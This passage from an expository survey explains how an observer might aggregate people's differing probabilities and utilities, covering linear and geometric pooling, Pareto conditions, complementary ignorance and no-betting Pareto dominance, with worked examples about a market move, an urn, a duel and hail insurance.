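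One then has to decide which beliefs are reasonable. Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, uses a set of reasonable beliefs for a different condition and suggests several ways to choose it. The set could contain every belief that fits the hard evidence, or every belief that someone in the group holds. The choice matters for the market. By Ann's utilities, moving is better if the road is more than 53 percent likely, and by Bob's, if it is less than 57 percent likely. If the evidence supported only figures from 54 to 56 percent, moving would be better by both their utilities under every reasonable belief. If Ann's 80 percent and Bob's 20 percent both count as reasonable, moving is worse by Bob's utilities at 80 percent and by Ann's at 20 percent.

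In a later talk, *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (2022), Billot and Qu suggest that belief weights could come from discussion. Each person repeatedly replaces their own probability with an average of everyone's, weighted by how much they trust each person, including themselves. In one two-person example, the first person trusts both people equally, while the second puts three quarters of the weight on their own opinion.

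If Ann and Bob trust each other like this, their probabilities for the road change from 80 and 20 percent to 50 and 35 percent after one round, and to about 42 and 39 percent after two. They eventually meet at 40 percent, the average of their original probabilities when Ann's has a weight of one third. At 40 percent, the observer values the move at −1 and rejects it, but this no longer overrules both people, because Ann now expects to lose from the move herself.

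However, these weights measure trust and self-confidence, not skill at forecasting. Bob has more influence than Ann only because he is less willing to change his mind. If Ann and Bob never have this discussion, the observer has to guess how much they would have trusted each other.

### Equal weights for everyone

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that a theory is incomplete if it lets the observer choose new weights for every decision. He adds that the formula for utilities can be trivially true, because when there are at least as many people as outcomes, a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions can usually equal any utility function. This happens even with the two people and three outcomes in the market example. An observer who assigns −1 to moving the market, with or without the road, is weighting Ann's and Bob's utilities by −1.4 and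 −3.4. Requiring positive weights would exclude this observer but still leave a wide choice of weights.

Brandl therefore looks for a single rule that covers every combination of individual preferences. His main condition is about someone who didn't care about anything and then acquires beliefs and tastes. Suppose society was indifferent between two options and this person now prefers one of them. Brandl gives an example where it is doubtful that society should prefer that option too, although this seems natural.

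| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | a in state 1, b in state 2 | c for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first person is indifferent between the risky option and c, and the newcomer prefers the risky option, but they value it for opposite reasons. Their utilities add up to 1 for the risky option in either state and 1.7 for c. Brandl's *restricted monotonicity* therefore requires society to follow the newcomer only if, for each option, the newcomer's beliefs give every outcome the same probability as society's earlier beliefs did.

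Another condition, *independence of redundant acts*, concerns options that add nothing new because everyone is indifferent between them and some other available option. Roughly, people's preferences about such options must not affect how society ranks the rest. Four simpler conditions complete the list:

- Society is indifferent between all options if everyone is.
- Nobody can impose their own belief on the others.
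- Small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in society's.
- It makes no difference who holds which preferences.

Brandl proves that, with at least three people and four outcomes, only one rule satisfies all six conditions, except possibly when everyone's tastes are identical or opposite. Under this rule, the observer averages the beliefs of everyone who isn't indifferent to everything, giving each person equal weight. The observer also rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and adds them up. This way of combining utilities is called *relative utilitarianism*.

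In the proof, restricted monotonicity and the first three simpler conditions ensure that a person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. Independence of redundant acts makes the weights constant, and the last condition on the list makes them equal across people. Without it, people could have different weights, but each person's weights would stay the same in every decision. Brandl compares his rule with one by Yves Sprumont, which adds up people's rescaled expected utilities. Sprumont's rule therefore keeps the full Pareto principle but gives up a single social belief.

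The market example is too small for Brandl's theorem but can still illustrate his rule. If the three outcomes are the only possible ones, Ann's utilities cover 17 units and Bob's cover 7. After rescaling, moving is worth 8/17 − 3/7 ≈ 0.04 with the road and −9/17 + 4/7 ≈ 0.04 without it, so the observer approves the move whatever the belief weights are. The two values are the same because the road takes Ann from her worst outcome to her best and Bob from his best to his worst, and rescaling makes these changes equal in size.

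Suppose we add a possible outcome in which the town demolishes Bob's house, and Bob's utility for it is −10. Nobody is proposing this, but Bob's utilities now span 14 units. Moving is then worth about 0.26 with the road and −0.24 without it, so the belief weights matter again. Brandl accepts that the method makes sense only if the set of outcomes includes the best and worst feasible outcomes for every person. For most real decisions, those outcomes are far from obvious.

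### Can one theorem justify both kinds of weights?

Equal utility weights have moral appeal because they treat people's interests alike. Equal belief weights are harder to defend, since people aren't equally good at predicting whether a road will be built. Pivato and Tchouante argue more generally that choosing social utilities is an ethical problem and choosing social beliefs is an epistemic one, so there is no reason to expect the same theorem to solve both.

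The observer could instead treat each person's belief weight as the probability that their view of the world is right. The weights then have to change with the evidence. Suppose the government can build the road only if parliament approves it, and Ann gave approval a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.3. If the observer starts with equal weights and parliament approves the road, Ann's weight should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent. Ann's probability that the road will be built rises to 0.8/0.9 ≈ 89 percent and Bob's rises to 0.2/0.3 ≈ 67 percent, so the observer's new probability is about 83 percent.

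An observer who kept equal weights, as Brandl's rule does, would arrive at 78 percent and give Bob as much influence after a bad forecast as before it. Franz Dietrich, whose work Brandl discusses, starts instead from the property for which Hammond recommended geometric pooling, that the order of learning and pooling shouldn't matter. Together with a weaker version of the restricted Pareto condition, this requirement leads to geometric pooling. But Dietrich's theorem also leaves open how much weight to give each person's opinion.

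Pivato and Tchouante show that linear pooling depends on unanimity binding even when the observer doesn't share the agreed probabilities. If unanimity binds only when the observer shares them, the observer's utilities must still be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights, but the observer's beliefs can be anything. For example, an observer who puts rain at 65 percent and a football win at 90 percent gives "heads and it rains, or tails and the team wins" a probability of 77.5 percent. The original condition forbids this because Ann and Bob both give the event 50 percent. The modified condition allows it because the observer doesn't share that probability, so Ann and Bob's indifference between bets on the event isn't binding.

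This weakens the case for deriving linear pooling from the restricted condition. Ann and Bob reached 50 percent for opposite reasons, and that kind of agreement made the duel suspicious. Their agreement that the coin is fair seems a much better reason for the observer to accept a probability. There may be other good reasons to average people's beliefs, but the theorem gives the observer little reason to do so when the only agreement is accidental.

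### Overruling people who agree

If we average beliefs and utilities separately, we sometimes reject what everyone wants, as with the market when Ann's beliefs have less than half the weight. We can see when this happens by pairing tastes with beliefs, as Levi does.

| | With Ann's beliefs | With Bob's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's tastes** | 4.6 | −5.6 |
| **Bob's tastes** | −1.6 | 2.6 |

The full Pareto principle depends only on 4.6 and 2.6, which combine each person's tastes with their own beliefs. An averaging observer uses all four numbers. The column under Ann's beliefs adds up to 3 and the column under Bob's adds up to −3, so equal weights on their beliefs give 0. If all four numbers were positive, no observer with non-negative weights could reject the move. An averaging observer can therefore overrule a unanimous preference only if someone would change their mind if they adopted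 another person's beliefs.

This limits the objection but doesn't remove it. Ann and Bob may have heard each other's arguments and kept their opinions, and Nehring's defence of people's right to make their own mistakes applies to them. Unlike the duellists, they could both be right to want the move, because a 55 percent chance of the road would make it worthwhile for each. An observer who gives Ann's beliefs 49 percent of the weight blocks the move because of a tiny difference in weights that is hard to justify. The case for overruling a unanimous preference is much stronger when the proposal would do badly in total whatever happens, as in the duel.

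People who know that the observer averages their beliefs also have a reason to misreport them. Bob wants the market moved because he thinks the road is 20 percent likely. If he reports 30 percent instead, and the observer uses equal weights, the average rises to 55 percent and the observer approves the move.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies this kind of strategic reporting. Under linear pooling and logarithmic utility, people's equilibrium reports correspond to the wealth shares of risk-neutral gamblers in a parimutuel market, where the winners divide the pool of stakes. The paper also gives a condition that a pooling rule must meet for some procedure to produce the rule's intended result even when people report strategically. An observer who relies on stated beliefs therefore has to consider what people stand to gain from their reports, as well as how much weight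 each belief deserves.

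## When private information defeats agreement

When people each know something the others don't, they can mislead an observer even if they report their beliefs honestly and agree about both the facts and what they want. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones.

### Two white balls

Suppose 10 percent of the balls are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who knows the proportions but hasn't seen either ball then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two).

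If Ann drew a white ball, the number is even only if Bob did too, so she answers 10 percent. If she drew a black ball, the number is even only if Bob's is also black, so she answers 90 percent. Bob reasons the same way.

| Ann's ball | Bob's ball | Chance of this pair | Ann's answer | Bob's answer | Even number of white balls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1% | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| White | Black | 9% | 10% | 90% | No |
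| Black | White | 9% | 90% | 10% | No |
| Black | Black | 81% | 90% | 90% | Yes |

If Ann and Bob both answer 10 percent, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even, although Ann and Bob each think this is unlikely. Averaging their answers still gives 10 percent. Neither of them has made a mistake, and they started with the same prior.

The example is artificial, but ordinary evidence can have the same effect. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a certain disease, and a positive test is 11 times as likely for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. Two doctors run independent tests on a patient, and each sees only their own positive result. One positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 11:99, so each doctor puts the probability at 10 percent. Together, the two results raise the odds to 121:99, or 55 percent. Both doctors think the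 patient is probably healthy, although their combined evidence suggests the opposite. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein find that people often don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can be strong evidence when taken together.

### Sharing the reports

Mongin expects such cases whenever people have different private information, the observer can learn about it only through their probabilities, and they haven't told each other those probabilities. In the urn example, the problem disappears if the observer reads out both answers. Ann then realises that Bob would have said 10 percent only if he had drawn a white ball, so she becomes certain that the number is even. Bob reaches the same conclusion from Ann's answer. Their new answers are unanimous and correct, and the observer can accept them.

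One round of sharing may not be enough. Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds, one can construct a case where the observer should still reject what everyone says. He connects this with Aumann's theorem, which requires people's probabilities to be common knowledge.

Even unlimited sharing of probabilities may not reveal what people have seen. If half the balls in the urn are white, Ann and Bob each answer 50 percent whatever they draw. Neither they nor the observer learn anything from these answers, so Ann and Bob continue to agree on 50 percent. But if they showed each other the balls, they would know whether the number was even.

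### Why the restricted Pareto condition has the same fault

Unanimous preferences can be misguided even when people agree about both probabilities and utilities. Mongin uses the urn to show this, and therefore rejects the natural remedy of making unanimous preferences binding only when people agree about both. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer cake to fruit. After drawing white balls, both would choose "cake if the number is odd, fruit if it is even" over the reverse. They agree that an odd number is more likely and that cake is better, so their unanimity is genuine by Mongin's definition, but the observer knows that the number is even and they will get fruit.

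The connection between opinions and preferences is general. If we set everyone's utility at 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, each person's expected utility from "cake if E happens, fruit otherwise" is the probability they assign to E. When everyone thinks E is more likely than F, they all prefer the bet on E to the same bet on F. An observer who maximises expected utility and respects these preferences must also think E is more likely.

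Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this problem *complementary ignorance* in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* and use it to argue against the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues. Pivato and Tchouante illustrate it with a triangle that has a central region and three corners, where the true state is somewhere in the triangle. In a simplified version of their numbers, everyone starts by giving the centre a probability of 10 percent and each corner 30 percent.

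Ann then learns privately that the state is in the centre or the first corner, Bob that it is in the centre or the second corner, and the observer that it is in the centre or the third. Each of them now gives the centre a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25 percent, and the three corners together 75 percent. Ann and Bob therefore both prefer "cake if the state is in a corner, fruit if it is in the centre" to the reverse. Since they agree on the relevant probabilities, the restricted condition requires the observer to share this preference. But if any two of the three compared what they had learned, they would know that the state is in the centre.

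In this example, the observer also puts the centre at 25 percent. The condition therefore gives the wrong answer even if we restrict it to cases where the observer shares the agreed probabilities.

Pivato and Tchouante add that an observer who knows enough to apply the condition could have avoided the mistake. Ann's zero probabilities for the second and third corners show that she has ruled them out, and Bob's zeros show what he has ruled out. Linear pooling hides this information. With equal weights, it gives the first two corners 37.5 percent each and the centre 25 percent.

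Geometric pooling does better here. It multiplies powers of people's probabilities, so any region that Ann or Bob has ruled out gets zero, and the centre gets 100 percent. It gives the right answer whenever people share a prior, the states describe what everyone has observed, and the weights are positive and add up to one. This is because each person's probability for a state they haven't ruled out is a constant multiple of the prior, so the weighted product is also a constant multiple of the prior for the states that nobody has ruled out.

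If we apply geometric pooling to the four rows of the urn table, only the row with two white balls keeps a positive probability. If we apply it to just "even" and "odd", we get 10 percent, which is wrong. So the method works only with detailed probabilities, and an observer could usually work out from those what people had seen anyway.

### Almost-objective uncertainty

The restricted condition covers every event that people happen to agree about. Pivato and Tchouante instead look for events that people would agree about no matter what they had learned.

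Suppose the state is how full a reservoir will be tomorrow, measured as a fraction x between 0 and 1. Ann thinks high levels are more likely, with a probability density of 2x. Bob thinks low levels are more likely, with a density of 2(1 − x). They assign the following probabilities to each decimal digit of x being odd.

| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
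| **Bob** | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% |

Each further digit divides the possible levels into narrower strips that are alternately even and odd. Ann's density barely changes between neighbouring strips, and neither does Bob's, so both give an even digit a probability close to 50 percent. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why we can reasonably assign probabilities to a roulette wheel's results without knowing exactly how it produces them. The economist Mark Machina later named it *almost-objective uncertainty*. Digits can also imitate other lotteries. If 0 gives one prize, 1 or 2 a second, 3 to 5 a third and 6 to 9 a fourth, the chances approach 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

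The axiom that Pivato and Tchouante build on this, *Almost-Objective Pareto*, is very weak. It applies when two acts depend on the same digit and everyone prefers the first act, for all digits far enough along, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. It then requires only that the observer not prefer the second act by such a margin.

Their theorem assumes that everyone ranks some pair of lotteries over outcomes in the same order, along with some technical conditions. The axiom then holds exactly when the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights. For distant digits, everyone's expected utilities are almost the same as they would be for a lottery with known odds, so Harsanyi's reasoning applies.

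The axiom doesn't restrict the observer's beliefs, because the observer can have almost any opinion about the reservoir's level and still give the thousandth digit an even chance of being odd. Private information makes no difference for the same reason. If Ann learns that the reservoir will be more than half full, her probability that the third digit is odd moves only from 50.05 to 50.03 percent. Even if she learns the third digit itself, and so disagrees with Bob about it, they will still agree about digits much further along.

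This robustness limits the axiom's usefulness. Nobody's decisions depend on the thousandth digit of a reservoir's level, and the axiom doesn't determine how likely an observer should think a dry summer or a new road is. Pivato and Tchouante link social beliefs to individual ones with a separate condition, Dichotomous Pareto. But that condition covers the bets on cake and fruit, since they have two outcomes that everyone ranks alike. An observer who follows it must therefore give an even number of white balls a probability of 10 percent. So only their theorem about utilities is unaffected by complementary ignorance.

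Mongin and Pivato reach a similar result by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty, such as a coin toss and the weather. The observer must respect unanimous preferences between prospects that depend only on the coin. This and their other conditions make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, but do not tie the observer's probabilities for the weather to anyone else's.

### Pooling before or after the news

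When everyone sees the same evidence, the problem is different. Linear pooling can give different probabilities depending on whether the observer pools people's opinions before or after they update, as it did with the farmers' odds on a dry summer. The order can also change the decision.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, demonstrates this with a version of the duel that has three states.

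| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First man's probabilities** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Second man's probabilities** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The first man wins the duel only if he is stronger and the second man doesn't have a better weapon. Both men now learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. The first man's probability of winning rises to 0.85/0.90 = 94.4 percent. The second man now thinks they are equally likely to win. With equal weights, the group's probability that the first man will win is as follows.

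| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear pooling** | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| **Geometric pooling** | 80.5% | 80.5% |

In this version, the second man doesn't mind dying. The average of the two men's utilities is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, so the group should fight only if the first man has more than an 80 percent chance of winning. A group that uses linear pooling would plan to fight if it learned there was no better weapon. But if it pooled the men's opinions again after learning this, it would refuse to fight.

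A bookmaker could exploit this inconsistency to make the group lose money whatever happens. Before the news, the group would pay €83.33 for a ticket that pays €100 if the first man is stronger, with a refund if the second man has a better weapon. It would also pay €6 for a ticket that pays €10 if the second man doesn't have a better weapon, since it thinks this is 60 percent likely. If he has one, the group gets the refund but loses the €6. If he doesn't, the group gains €4 on the second ticket but now values the first at only €72.22. If it sells the first ticket back at that price, it loses €11.11 on that ticket and €7.11 overall.

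A short calculation shows why geometric pooling avoids this problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the evidence has probability L(s) in state s. Updating multiplies each person's probability for s by L(s) and rescales. If the weights are v₁ to vₙ, pooling these updated probabilities gives, before rescaling:

[P₁(s)L(s)]^v₁ × … × [Pₙ(s)L(s)]^vₙ = L(s)^(v₁ + … + vₙ) × P₁(s)^v₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^vₙ

When the weights add up to one, L(s) appears once, as it does when the observer pools first. If the two farmers' opinions about a dry summer each had a weight of 1, their pooled odds would be 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. News that doubles everyone's odds should raise this to 4.5, but doubling each farmer's odds before pooling would give 18 × 1/2 = 9, because the method counts the news twice.

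Private evidence is another matter. For the two doctors, geometric pooling of their opinions about the disease still gives 10 percent instead of 55.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks which ways of combining preferences would make a group fully rational. He assumes that individuals maximise expected utility, and considers rules that give the group an expected-utility preference for each combination of individual preferences. There are finitely many states and outcomes, and consequences can be lotteries with known odds. There must be at least one state that everyone considers possible. Dietrich then imposes three conditions.

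- **Dynamic Rationality:** if everyone learns the same event, the group's new preferences must be its old ones updated by Bayes' rule, with its utilities unchanged.
- **Minimal Paretianism:** the group must respect unanimous preferences when everyone assigns the same probability to every event.
- **Continuity:** roughly, the group's preferences must not jump when people's preferences change slightly.

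He proves that only *linear-geometric* rules meet these conditions. Under such a rule, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and its probabilities come from geometric pooling with non-negative weights that add up to one. The theorem covers any finite number of states except two. With two states, any news either rules out neither state or leaves only one, so Dynamic Rationality has little effect and even linear pooling can satisfy it.

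Minimal Paretianism is weaker than the restricted Pareto condition, which applies whenever people agree on the probabilities of the events that matter for a choice, even if they disagree about other events. Dietrich needs the weaker condition because geometric pooling can change a probability that everyone shares. Suppose Ann gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. Ann and Bob's disagreement about the other two raises the group's probability for the first state above the 0.5 they both give it.

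Dietrich defends the weaker condition by arguing that people's agreement about one event can depend on conflicting beliefs about others. He holds that complete agreement can't be spurious in this way. But this claim depends on how much detail the states include. If the states list only possible diagnoses and leave out test results, the two doctors agree about every event. Minimal Paretianism then requires the group to accept their shared 10 percent, although neither doctor has seen all the evidence.

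### Should the order matter?

Yang (2024) argues in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* that the order of pooling and updating should sometimes matter, because people's earlier opinions help show whom to trust. In one example, an expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while another is certain that there is a severe outbreak. When both learn that there is an outbreak of some kind, the first expert becomes certain that it is mild.

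An observer who sees only the new opinions, and considers the experts equally credible, will think a mild outbreak and a severe one equally likely. But an observer who also knows their earlier opinions has reason to trust the first expert less, since that expert had thought an outbreak was unlikely.

Dietrich's theorem does not apply to these numbers because there is no state that both experts consider possible. But we can change the numbers slightly without affecting Yang's point.

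| | No outbreak | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First expert** | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Second expert** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Once both experts know that there is an outbreak, geometric pooling gives a 49 percent chance that it is mild. The two experts have equal influence, although the first had given an outbreak a 10 percent chance and the second 99 percent. An observer who averages the original opinions and then updates gets 17 percent, because the second expert's weight rises to about 91 percent, just as Ann's rose when parliament approved the road.

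This observer can stay consistent and avoid the loss by pooling people's opinions once and then updating their own probabilities. The bookmaker can exploit a group only if the group pools opinions again after the news. Dietrich's condition is therefore most appealing when a group has to form its beliefs from its members' current opinions alone. An observer with a record of past forecasts has a good reason to use that record, at least when the forecasts are evidence of skill.

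Yang proposes a weaker requirement, *Weak Commutativity*: the order must not matter if everyone gave the same probability to each state that the news has ruled out. In that case, everyone also gave the news itself the same probability, so it doesn't favour anyone's credibility. Yang proves that observers who satisfy the sure-thing principle and two unanimity conditions also satisfy Weak Commutativity exactly when they use linear pooling with fixed weights.

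Linear pooling works in these cases because everyone divides by the same number when they update. Suppose two experts both think there is a 50 percent chance of heavy rain this year. If it happens, one thinks heavy rain next year is 80 percent likely and the other thinks it is 20 percent likely. With equal weights, the result is 50 percent whether the observer averages before or after updating. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, similarly restrict new information to a "common ground" of propositions on which people already agree, and they also arrive at linear pooling.

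Yang shows that if the order must never matter and there are at least four states, the observer has to copy one expert. This doesn't contradict Dietrich's theorem, because Yang uses a stronger Pareto condition. Yang's experts disagree only about probabilities, and the observer evaluates their advice with a single utility function. If an option has higher expected utility under every expert's probabilities, the observer must prefer it too. Geometric pooling can violate this condition. For example, Ann and Bob would both prefer a certain 52 units of utility to a bet that pays 100 in the state they both put at 50 percent, but the observer would choose the bet.

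Yang also considers observers who violate the sure-thing principle out of caution or optimism. In the rain example, someone who sees only the final figures of 80 and 20 percent doesn't know why the experts disagree, and may be more cautious than someone who has seen their original forecasts. Weak Commutativity allows several rules for such observers. With three experts, for instance, the observer could value each option at the median of the experts' valuations.

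### Doubting the whole panel

Yang also gives a reason to depart from a unanimous preference when the experts have no private information and share the observer's tastes. In the example, a buyer consults several experts about an antique that may be bad or may be good in one of two ways. Buying it is worth 100 in either good state and −200 in the bad one, and not buying it is worth 0.

If every expert is certain of the first good state, a buyer who trusts them will buy. If instead some are certain of the first good state and the others are certain of the second, they all still value the purchase at 100. But they can't all be right, so the buyer now knows that some of the experts are completely certain and wrong. Yang thinks this can justify refusing to buy.

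If the buyer gives the bad state probability b, the purchase is worth 100(1 − b) − 200b = 100 − 300b, so refusing makes sense only if b is above one third. Averaging the experts' opinions can't produce a probability that high, since they all put it at zero. The buyer suspects that the experts know less than they claim, whereas the observer in the urn example rejected a shared opinion because Ann and Bob knew more together than either did alone.

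Yang nevertheless keeps the Pareto condition for the theorems and considers it more plausible when the panel is knowledgeable or represents the range of opinion in the population. Knowledge is the better reason for trusting the experts about the antique, because a panel can represent everyone's opinions and still be wrong. The buyer therefore needs some evidence of the experts' competence beyond the probabilities they report.

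## Betting, trade and welfare in markets

In a market, people can act on their own preferences without waiting for an observer to choose for the group. Economists usually count a voluntary trade as an improvement if it harms no outsider. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept this when people trade because their tastes differ, but not when they trade only because their beliefs differ. (Gilboa and Schmeidler had also worked on the restricted Pareto condition ten years earlier.)

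### Two trades with the same mathematics

Suppose Ann and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Ann gets 2 units of utility from an apple and 1 from a banana, and Bob gets the reverse. If Ann swaps her banana for Bob's apple, each person's utility rises from 3 to 4.

Now suppose each has a dollar instead, and they can bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Both are *risk neutral*, meaning they care only about how much money they expect to have. Ann thinks the probability of a high price is 2/3, and Bob thinks it is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is high and Bob will get both if it isn't. Each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, which is a gain of about 33 cents.

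In the standard economic model of markets, Ann and Bob's bet on a price is the same trade as swapping an apple for a banana. "A dollar if the price is high" replaces the apple, "a dollar if it is low" replaces the banana, and the utilities are the same except for their scale. But if q is the probability of a high price, Ann's expected gain from the bet is 2q − 1 and Bob's is 1 − 2q. These add up to zero, so no single probability gives both a positive expected gain. The fruit swap doesn't have this problem, because neither person's gain depends on being right about anything.

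Savage's theory derives probabilities and utilities from the same choices, so someone could object that they are just parts of a formula that describes behaviour. Gilboa and colleagues consider this view coherent but reply that economists don't usually treat the two alike. In economic models, new information changes people's probabilities but not their utilities, and it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is but not what one's tastes should be.

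Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, illustrate the difference between trade based on tastes and trade based on beliefs with a ring that its owner will sell for $100. One buyer wants it because he finds it beautiful. Another wants it because he thinks it will let him see the future, which the seller doesn't believe. The second sale happens only because either the buyer or the seller is wrong.

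### No-betting Pareto dominance

Suppose people are considering a trade that would replace act g with act f. A person is *involved* if there is at least one state in which she is not indifferent between the two outcomes. Act f *no-betting Pareto dominates* act g if at least one person is involved and two conditions hold:

- Everyone involved strictly prefers f to g, given their own probabilities and utilities.
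- There is a single probability function P* such that, for every person i who is involved, Σ P*(s)Uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ P*(s)Uᵢ(g(s)).

The first condition is close to the ordinary Pareto principle. The second requires that some shared set of beliefs would make everyone want the trade. This is much easier to satisfy than the restricted Pareto condition, which requires actual agreement.

The bet on oil fails the second condition, and Gilboa and colleagues prove that every bet does. They define a bet as a voluntary trade that only redistributes money among people who would otherwise face no risk, and they assume that nobody likes risk for its own sake. If these people all used the same probability, they would give up a sure amount only for a higher expected amount, and a redistribution can't raise everyone's expected amount.

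Insurance is different because the buyer faces a risk before the trade. Suppose a farmer will have €400,000 at the end of the year, or €144,000 if it hails. His utility is the square root of his wealth in thousands of euros, so it is 20 without hail and 12 with hail. He thinks hail is 40 percent likely. A risk-neutral insurer thinks it is 10 percent likely and offers three contracts.

| | Farmer's wealth without hail | Farmer's wealth with hail | Farmer gains if hail is | Insurer gains if hail is |
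|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full insurance** | €324,000 | €324,000 | above 25% | below 29.7% |
| **Insurance plus a bet** | €289,000 | €400,000 | above 27.3% | below 30.2% |
| **Large bet on hail** | €256,000 | €576,000 | above 25% | below 25% |

With full insurance, the farmer's utility is 18 whatever happens. Without it, his expected utility is 20 − 8q if hail has probability q, so he gains from insurance when q is above 25 percent. The insurer receives €76,000 if there is no hail and pays €180,000 if there is. In thousands of euros, its expected profit is 76(1 − q) − 180q = 76 − 256q, which is positive when q is below 29.7 percent. A shared probability of 27 percent would therefore justify the contract for both, although neither holds that belief.

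The farmer and the insurer want all three contracts and like the large bet best. But there is no shared probability at which the large bet would benefit both of them, so it fails the second condition.

The contract in the middle row combines insurance with a bet on hail, because it leaves the farmer richer if it hails than if it doesn't. A 29 percent probability of hail still justifies the contract for both sides, since the value of the insurance outweighs the risk added by the bet. But if the farmer already has full insurance, he gains from switching to this contract only if hail is more than 33.3 percent likely, and the insurer gains only if it is less than 31.5 percent likely. No single probability meets both conditions, so the bet can't be justified as a separate trade, even though it can be as part of the whole contract.

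### What a failed trade reveals

Gilboa and colleagues give an equivalent test for the second condition that doesn't involve a shared probability. We give each person involved a weight, with no negative weights and at least one positive one, and add up their weighted utilities in each state. A shared probability that meets the condition exists exactly when, for every choice of weights, this total is higher with the trade than without it in at least one state.

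For the bet on oil, equal weights show that no shared probability exists. The total is 2 in both states, with or without the bet. The contracts take slightly more work:

| | Change in farmer's utility (no hail, hail) | Change in insurer's money, in thousands of euros (no hail, hail) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full insurance** | −2, +6 | +76, −180 |
| **Large bet on hail** | −4, +12 | +144, −432 |

If the farmer has a weight of w and the insurer has a weight of 1, full insurance raises the weighted total in the no-hail state when w is below 38 and in the hail state when w is above 30. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so a shared probability exists. With a weight of 36 for the farmer, the large bet leaves the total unchanged in both states.

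The proof uses a game between two players. The first picks a state, the second picks one of the people involved, and the first player's payoff is that person's gain or loss in that state. A shared probability justifies the trade exactly when picking the state at random with that probability gives the first player a positive expected payoff, whichever person the second player picks. The second player can also pick at random, and the probabilities he uses are the weights on the people. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can guarantee a positive expected payoff exactly when, for every set of weights, she could get one if she knew the weights in advance. Her best reply to known weights can always be a single state.

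A second theorem concerns what an outsider can learn from the trade. If the farmer and the insurer agree on full insurance, a bookmaker who knows their utilities can infer that the farmer's probability of hail is above 25 percent and the insurer's is below 29.7 percent. Both might think the probability is 27 percent, so the bookmaker has no proof that they disagree. But if they agree on the large bet, the bookmaker knows that 25 percent lies between their probabilities. He can then offer them opposite sides of a small bet at odds of 3 to 1, which both would accept even if they were fully insured, and keep a small fee whether or not it hails.

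Gilboa and colleagues prove that this works in general for trades in money. If a voluntary trade fails the second condition, a bookmaker who doesn't know the people's probabilities can use it to design a bet that at least two of them would accept from any riskless position. He can't do this with a trade that meets the condition, so only the trades that fail it prove that people's probabilities differ.

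### Justifying a trade with a probability nobody holds

The shared probability is hypothetical, so it can be one that everyone considers absurd. In an example from the same paper, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income that they can put into a joint project.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abigail's return** | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Bart's return** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Abigail's probability** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
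| **Bart's probability** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both are risk neutral, and both want to invest because each expects 3. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the project passes the no-betting test. But it passes only because of state 3, which both consider impossible. Without state 3, their expected returns add up to 3 at any shared probability, so they can't both be above 2.

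Gilboa and colleagues defend this result. Like Yang's antique buyer, they doubt even shared opinions when at least one person is completely certain of something false. They also want to reject as few voluntary trades as possible. Their test is practical, because a regulator can apply it without knowing anyone's beliefs.

But they admit that this makes the result depend on how one describes the states. Someone could make a failing trade pass by adding a state in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss". Adding states doesn't help a pure bet, because a bet only redistributes money and so can't benefit everyone in any state. The loophole matters for projects that could create wealth, including many real investments.

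### Testing every mixture of people's beliefs

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, restrict the observer to *reasonable* beliefs. In their main version, these are all the weighted averages of people's probabilities with non-negative weights. Under their *belief-neutral* criterion, the observer checks whether a conclusion holds for all of these averages, rather than choosing one as linear pooling requires.

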